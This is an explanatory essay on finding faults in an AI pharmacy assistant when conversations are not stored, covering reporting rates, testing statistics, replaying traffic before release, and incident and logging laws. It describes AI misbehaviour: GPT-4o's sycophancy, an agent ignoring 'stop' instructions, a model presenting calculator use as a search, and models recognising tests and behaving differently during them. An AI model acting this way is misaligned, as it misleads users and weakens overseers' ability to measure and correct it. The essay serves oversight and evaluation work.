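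Conversations with an assistant are more complicated because users can edit an old question or ask for a new answer. A customer might press "regenerate" 40 times until a wrong dose appeared. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) records these alternatives as branches and combines all of a user's conversations into a single fingerprint that both the user and the server sign. For 21 kilobytes of text, this took 0.9% more space.

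Xing and colleagues designed VCT to provide evidence for courts and auditors, and it may preserve too much for a ZDR customer. When a user deletes a conversation, VCT keeps cryptographic evidence of the conversation's earlier state. This evidence doesn't reveal the text, but it would still be a trace for a user who wanted none. For most complaints about the pharmacy's assistant, tags stored on the phone would be enough.

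### One report every five days

These tags are useless if nobody complains. If 1 in 500 people harmed by failure A reports it, and there are 100 wrong doses a day, the chain would receive one genuine report every five days on average. About one in 16 gaps between reports would last more than two weeks.

The rate of 1 in 500 is invented, but it is easy to see how it could arise. A customer has to notice that something is wrong, connect it with the assistant and then bother to report it. If 10% notice, 20% of those suspect the assistant and 10% of those send a report, the result is

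0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

A better report button improves only the last step, in which people who suspect the assistant report it. Even if all of them did, the chain would hear from only two of the 100 people each day.

Reporting rates measured in medicine are higher but still low. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, covered 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, so about 1 in 17 reached the reporting system. Those systems depend largely on doctors and other professionals who can recognize side effects, so customers of a pharmacy app would probably report a smaller share of their problems. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI assistants, and a provider with zero retention couldn't easily calculate one because it doesn't know how many people were harmed.

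Low rates make trends hard to see. The chain would expect six genuine reports in a 30-day month. If an update doubled the number of wrong doses, the chain would expect 12, but about one ordinary month in 50 brings 12 or more. A campaign encouraging people to report could produce the same rise. The six-shop chain, with one wrong dose every three or four days, would wait about four and a half years for its first report.

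The reports that do arrive can also give a false picture of the fault. Suppose 18 of the day's 100 wrong doses make the customer visibly ill, and 1 in 100 of those customers reports it. The other 82 cause no obvious symptoms at first, perhaps because the dose was too low to work, and only 1 in 4,100 of those customers reports it. The total is still one report every five days:

18 / 100 + 82 / 4,100 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2 a day.

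But nine out of ten reports are now about the 18% of errors that cause visible illness. A pharmacist who read them would conclude that the assistant mostly recommends too much, when it may more often recommend too little. Engineers might then fix the smaller part of the problem.

Mistaken complaints are less of a worry. If 1 in 50,000 customers with a correct answer complained, the chain would receive about 20 mistaken reports a day, or 100 for every genuine one. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would have a similar ratio. But each report comes with its text, so a pharmacist could read all 20 in a morning. One genuine report is also enough to establish that the fault exists and give engineers an example to work from.

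### What users liked and what they complained about

A version of failure B happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and encourage their impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

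The tests before launch are a reason for caution about relying on ratings. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon began posting examples online, and the BBC reported that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

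A thumbs-up records whether someone enjoyed a reply when they read it. People who posted complaints were judging whether the assistant should talk that way at all, and they could compare their examples with other people's. So the pharmacy should never treat rising ratings as evidence that an update is safe, and should be very careful about training on them.

Public complaints don't depend on the provider keeping logs, because users post their own copies of conversations. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a small share of annoyed users produced many complaints. The pharmacy has far fewer users, and most people don't discuss their prescriptions in public.

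### A complaint from the BBC

In the best-known case involving Apple, the BBC complained about false information shown under its name. Apple Intelligence can summarize a group of notifications on an iPhone. In December 2024, it displayed a summary attributed to the BBC saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The BBC announced on December 13 that it had complained to Apple.

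More errors followed, including a summary in early January that named the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final. Apple told the BBC on January 6 that it would label the summaries more clearly, and encouraged users to report any that looked wrong. Ten days later, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software.

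A model on the phone writes these summaries, so Apple wouldn't ordinarily have a copy to check. Apple's suggestion that users report errors was also of limited use, because a reader who sees a false headline attributed to a trusted broadcaster will probably believe it. The BBC knew at once that the headline was false, and it had a reputation to protect.

When the assistant gives a parent a wrong dose, the family doctor or the pharmacist at the counter is in the same position as the BBC, so the chain should give them a way to report it too. They won't have the conversation, but they can ask the parent to open the app and send it.

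### People who never used the assistant

An agent can harm people who have never used it. Suppose a pharmacy's agent sends a doctor's office 40 requests for the same prescription, or takes an appointment that belongs to someone else. The receptionist who has to deal with this has no account or transcript, and no button for reporting the problem.

Existing reporting forms are useful mainly to outsiders who can see the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, but probably nobody shared the conversation that led to 40 prescription requests.

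The pharmacy chain could put a contact address and a task number on every message and order its agent sends. The receptionist could quote the number for the chain to look up in its order system. A signature from the provider would also show whether the agent sent the request, since a fraudster could easily put the chain's name on a fake one.

Outside researchers have fewer problems with evidence because they run their own tests and keep their own transcripts. But they need permission to test and someone to report their findings to. Providers' terms often forbid probing for harmful behavior, and researchers who do it anyway may lose their accounts or face legal threats.

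Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025) proposed borrowing from computer security, where companies have long accepted reports from strangers. They called for rules of conduct for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. They also asked providers to run disclosure programs that cover far more than security holes, and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Because a flaw in one model may exist in others, they wanted a shared way to send each report to everyone affected.

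Companies have since made some progress on legal protection and rewards. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who find security flaws, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research that companies can adopt. In March, OpenAI opened a public reward program for reports of safety problems, alongside its older one for security flaws.

Such programs work best for faults that a researcher can reproduce on demand. They are more likely to catch an agent that often ignores instructions to stop than an assistant that gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 exchanges. Passing reports on is the hardest part of the proposal, and it matters a great deal to companies like the pharmacy chain. If a researcher finds the fault in a travel company's assistant built on the same model, the chain will learn of it only if the travel company or the provider tells it.

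## Testing the assistant and confirming a fault without a transcript

A pharmacy chain that can't read its customers' conversations with an assistant can still test the assistant by asking it questions. Its testers write the questions, so they can keep the replies for as long as they like without storing anything a customer said.

1. Pharmacists write questions and the correct answers. A language model produces more versions by varying the drug, the patient's age and weight, and the spelling.
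2. A program sends the questions through the chain's ordinary app from test accounts, so the assistant receives its real instructions and can use its real tools. The program runs every night, and again after any update to the model, the instructions or the tools.
3. The program saves each reply and compares the dose with a reference table.
4. A pharmacist reads every reply that the program marks as wrong.
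5. If the agent places an order, the order system recognizes the test account and cancels the order before anyone packs it. The agent itself gets no sign that the account is special.

False positives, which made the live counts hard to interpret, matter much less in testing. If the program wrongly marks 1 correct reply in 1,000, a run of 30,000 tests produces about 30 false alarms, and a pharmacist can dismiss them in a morning.

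### What 30,000 clean tests show

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)^n.

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 30,000 tests in a row pass, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

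In failure A the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 tests would produce three wrong doses on average. At 3,000 tests a night, that takes ten nights, and the count restarts with every update. A chain that updates its assistant weekly could run at most 21,000 tests on each version, enough to show only that the rate is below 1 in 7,000.

Tests are worse at showing trends. If an update doubled the rate, 30,000 tests would produce about six wrong doses instead of three, but even at the old rate, about one run in 12 would produce six or more. To detect the doubling reliably, the chain would need about 300,000 tests, which would produce about 60 wrong doses instead of 30.

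Repeating questions helps less than it seems to. If testers ask 300 questions 100 times each, they send 30,000 messages but cover only 300 situations. If a fault always appears in 1 situation in 100 and never in the others, they have a 5% chance of missing it.

The result also applies only to the kinds of conversation the testers tried. Suppose all 100 of the day's wrong doses come from 10,000 questions about liquid medicines for children. The failure rate among those questions is 1 in 100, so 300 tests on that subject would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. But 30,000 tests about tablets for adults would all pass.

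This makes testing especially useful for detecting failure C. The agent carries on in 1 of every 25 tasks in which a customer tells it to stop. Testers can say "stop" in every test, so 75 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Each test has to run long enough for the software to trim the instruction from the conversation, because the agent will probably obey an instruction that is still there.

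For failure B, testers can send the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions of the assistant. If the old version gave about 100 flattering replies and the new one gave 300, that would confirm the failure before any customer received the update. Nobody can write a test for failure D, but a person or a model can search the saved replies for anything strange, which works if one of the questions happens to trigger the failure.

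### Evidence from deployments that keep records

The provider usually runs the same model for people whose conversations it stores, such as users of its consumer app or customers who have agreed to share data. If the model misstates doses in those conversations, it probably does so at the pharmacy too.

The overall failure rate doesn't carry over, because people ask different things in different places. Suppose 1 consumer conversation in 1,000 is about a dose, and the model gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong. The consumer app then has one wrong dose per million conversations. At the pharmacy, where 1 exchange in 10 might be about a dose, the same model would produce 1 in 10,000. The provider can correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each kind of question and weighting it by the pharmacy's own mix:

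pharmacy rate = sum over kinds of (share at the pharmacy × failure rate elsewhere).

The shares can come from topic labels, which the provider can count without keeping text.

The correction fails if the assistant behaves differently on the same question. The chain's instructions might tell the assistant to answer in one sentence, and it may then not ask about a child's weight, as it would have in a longer answer. The chain might also have connected the assistant to a drug database, which could prevent some errors and introduce others. A consumer app with no ordering tool has no cases of failure C to count.

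### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Records from one deployment can also supply realistic questions for testing the next model. In a December 2025 blog post, OpenAI described evaluations built from production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method has five steps.

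1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed.
4. Use another model to count known kinds of misbehavior, which gives a forecast of how common each will be.
5. After release, make the same counts on real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

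OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 messages, the actual rate might be 7 or 15.

OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models fail, and they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests are "not representative of average production traffic". For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. Half of the difficult prompts' misses concerned extremist content,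 where the tests had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a change.

Replaying did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and on average it was no better. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. That result is more useful to a safety team, which mostly wants to know whether an update has made something worse.

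The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real service. If the setup had matched the service perfectly, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

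Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things in the world. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the team had a language model imitate the tools. When this model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, another model could no longer distinguish the imitated tools from the real ones. The pharmacy would need a similar imitation of its order system.

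The method can also find faults that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. In a sample of about 700,000 messages, they expected to find any new misbehavior more common than about 1 in 35,000. Failure D, at 1 in 10,000, would be well above that rate. But the estimate assumes that the auditor notices anything that occurs at least ten times, and they have tried the audit on only one new misbehavior, calculator hacking.

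### Can a zero-retention customer use this?

The 1.3 million conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business and API customers, so the forecasts don't cover assistants like the pharmacy's.

Public conversations are one substitute for missing logs. When the team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. That is surprisingly good for such old data. The pharmacy chain could select public conversations about medicines, add its own instructions and run them through a new model. Its forecasts would probably be less accurate than OpenAI's, because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and the team was forecasting ChatGPT's behavior.

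The provider could also replay the pharmacy's own exchanges while they are in memory. The customer would see only the current model's reply. The new model would answer the same question, a classifier would label both replies, and the server would delete everything except the counts. This would compare the two models on the same customers' questions on the same day. However, the server would have to generate a second answer to each replayed question, and nobody could read the new model's replies afterwards.

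### Models that recognize a test

Tests are informative only if the assistant treats a tester as it would treat a customer, and models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it recognized at least 98.9% of every ordinary kind of test. It classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of replayed ones. Tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a question looked like an exam. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) used 12 models as judges and also found that leading models told tests from real use far better than chance.

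Models that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or behave better during it, but there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one such evaluation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

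The rule of three is weaker if the assistant recognizes some tests and always behaves well in those. If it recognizes a share s of n tests, only n × (1 − s) of them are informative. At 90% recognition, 30,000 clean tests count as 3,000 and show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

This is probably too pessimistic for wrong doses. A model that hasn't learned the right dose can't supply it just because someone is testing it, though it might answer more carefully. The concern is more serious for flattery and ignored instructions, because a model may be able to avoid both when a conversation looks like a test.

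*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. Some tasks are so dramatic that they can suggest a test to the model, however well the testers imitate a real service. The pharmacy has an advantage because a question about cough syrup looks like the ones its assistant gets all day. Its testers mainly need to copy the surroundings by using the ordinary app, writing as customers do, and spreading the tests over many accounts and hours.

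The provider can check whether the model distinguishes tests from real use without storing customers' text. While each exchange is in memory, a classifier can read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. If that happens in 1 live exchange in 5,000 but 1 test in 10, the tests need rewriting. If the rates match, the tests may be realistic, or the model may be detecting them without mentioning it in its reasoning.

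### From an alarm to a confirmed fault

Suppose the pharmacy's wrong-dose flags rise from 1,090 a day to 1,180. The provider first checks that the classifier hasn't changed and is still running on every exchange. Then the provider has to find out what went wrong without seeing the conversations.

To find the source, the provider divides the flags by time, model version, instructions and route into the service. All 90 extra flags come from the Spanish version of the app, which received new instructions on Tuesday. That version handles 50,000 exchanges a day and normally produces about 55 flags, give or take 7. It now produces 145, an unmistakable rise that was barely noticeable in the national total.

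Searching this way also produces false leads. If the provider divides the flags into 200 groups, at least one group will be 2.7 standard deviations above normal by chance on about half of all days. A rise after an update may have nothing to do with the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions may explain some of that variation.

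Testers now try to reproduce the fault by sending Spanish questions to the assistant while it runs with Tuesday's instructions. If the classifier's recall is 90%, the 90 extra flags mean about 100 extra wrong doses, which brings the failure rate in the Spanish app to roughly 1 in 480. About 1,430 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The testers might find that the assistant sometimes leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence, where it means "eleven".

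Reproduction often fails because the test setup differs from the real one, as happened with calculator hacking. The chain should therefore save a copy of the model version, instructions, settings, tool software and drug database whenever it changes any of them. These copies don't contain customers' words, so the chain can keep them even under zero retention.

**Asking customers.** If the provider's flags are linked to accounts, the chain can write to the 145 customers with flagged exchanges. It should tell them to check their dose with a pharmacist and ask them to send the conversation if their app still has it. If one in ten agrees, the chain will receive about 14 conversations, of which roughly nine will contain a real error. If the flags aren't linked to accounts, the chain would have to write to all 50,000 people who used the Spanish app that day. If 2% sent their conversations, about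 two of those 1,000 conversations would contain a wrong dose.

The chain restores the old instructions. If the new ones caused the extra flags, the count from the Spanish app should fall back to about 55 within a day. If it stays near 145, the chain has the wrong explanation and must keep looking.

If an error could kill someone, the chain should roll back before investigating. It loses little, because testers can run the saved copy of the faulty setup on a separate server.

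Questions that exposed the fault should then become part of the nightly tests. After incidents with an agent built for long tasks, OpenAI similarly turned the failures it had observed into tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in real use.

### What providers have to report

Two American state laws require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The pharmacy chain has no duty to report under either law unless it trains a frontier model itself.

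California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings). New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has (bill text, New York State Senate). An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the limit to 24 hours. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

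Most of the pharmacy's failures would not count as critical safety incidents in New York. The state's list covers injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident, and involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. An assistant that gives 100 people a day the wrong dose isn't covered, even if some of them die.

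Failure C might qualify if a customer took the unwanted medicine and became ill. The New York law doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that ignores "stop".

A developer with zero retention can still report an incident. On New York's form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, none of which requires a transcript. But both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that never learns of an injury never has to report it. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, because a reproduced fault and a few customers' complaints could meet it. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

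### The duty to keep logs in Europe

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous, helping its maker monitor it after sale, and monitoring its operation.

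These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

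A pharmacy assistant that answers general questions and moves appointments is probably not high-risk. If regulators treated it as a medical device because it gives dosing advice, it might be high-risk, and the 2028 date would then apply.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force |
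| RAISE Act, New York | Developers of frontier models | Report them within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | The company that markets a high-risk system | Build in logging; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organization that uses a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed to the same dates |
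| GDPR | Whoever decides how to use personal data | Keep no more than necessary | In force |

Who has to keep the logs depends on whose product it is. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. If the pharmacy chain offers the assistant under its own brand, the chain may be the provider, even though another company runs the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that a provider must keep only logs "under their control". If the model company deletes each exchange under a zero-retention contract, the main duty to keep logs could therefore remain with the chain.

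Zero retention conflicts with the AI Act only if the logs the Act requires must contain conversations. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events and doesn't mention prompts or replies. For failure C, a log of stop instructions and orders, without their text, would probably be enough. For failure A, a log of classifier flags can't show which flags were real errors, so a regulator might reasonably decide that it doesn't identify dangerous situations. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, which may clarify this.

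If the regulator wanted text, the chain could keep it while the model company still deleted its own copy, but the chain would have to give up its promise to customers.

But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows an organization to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimization, and it protects health data especially strictly. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. The GDPR lets a company keep data that another law requires, so it wouldn't excuse the chain from logging, but the chain would have to justify everything it put in the log.

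According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, providers must give regulators access to the logs during an inquiry. The EU's AI Office can also order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary to check compliance, but only for some systems, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model. Such an order could override a zero-retention promise from that day on, but it couldn't recover exchanges the company had already deleted.

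If the chain had to keep some text, it could keep only the exchanges its classifiers flag. At 1,090 flags a day, six months of storage would hold about 200,000 exchanges instead of 180 million, but it would include cases of failure D only by chance.
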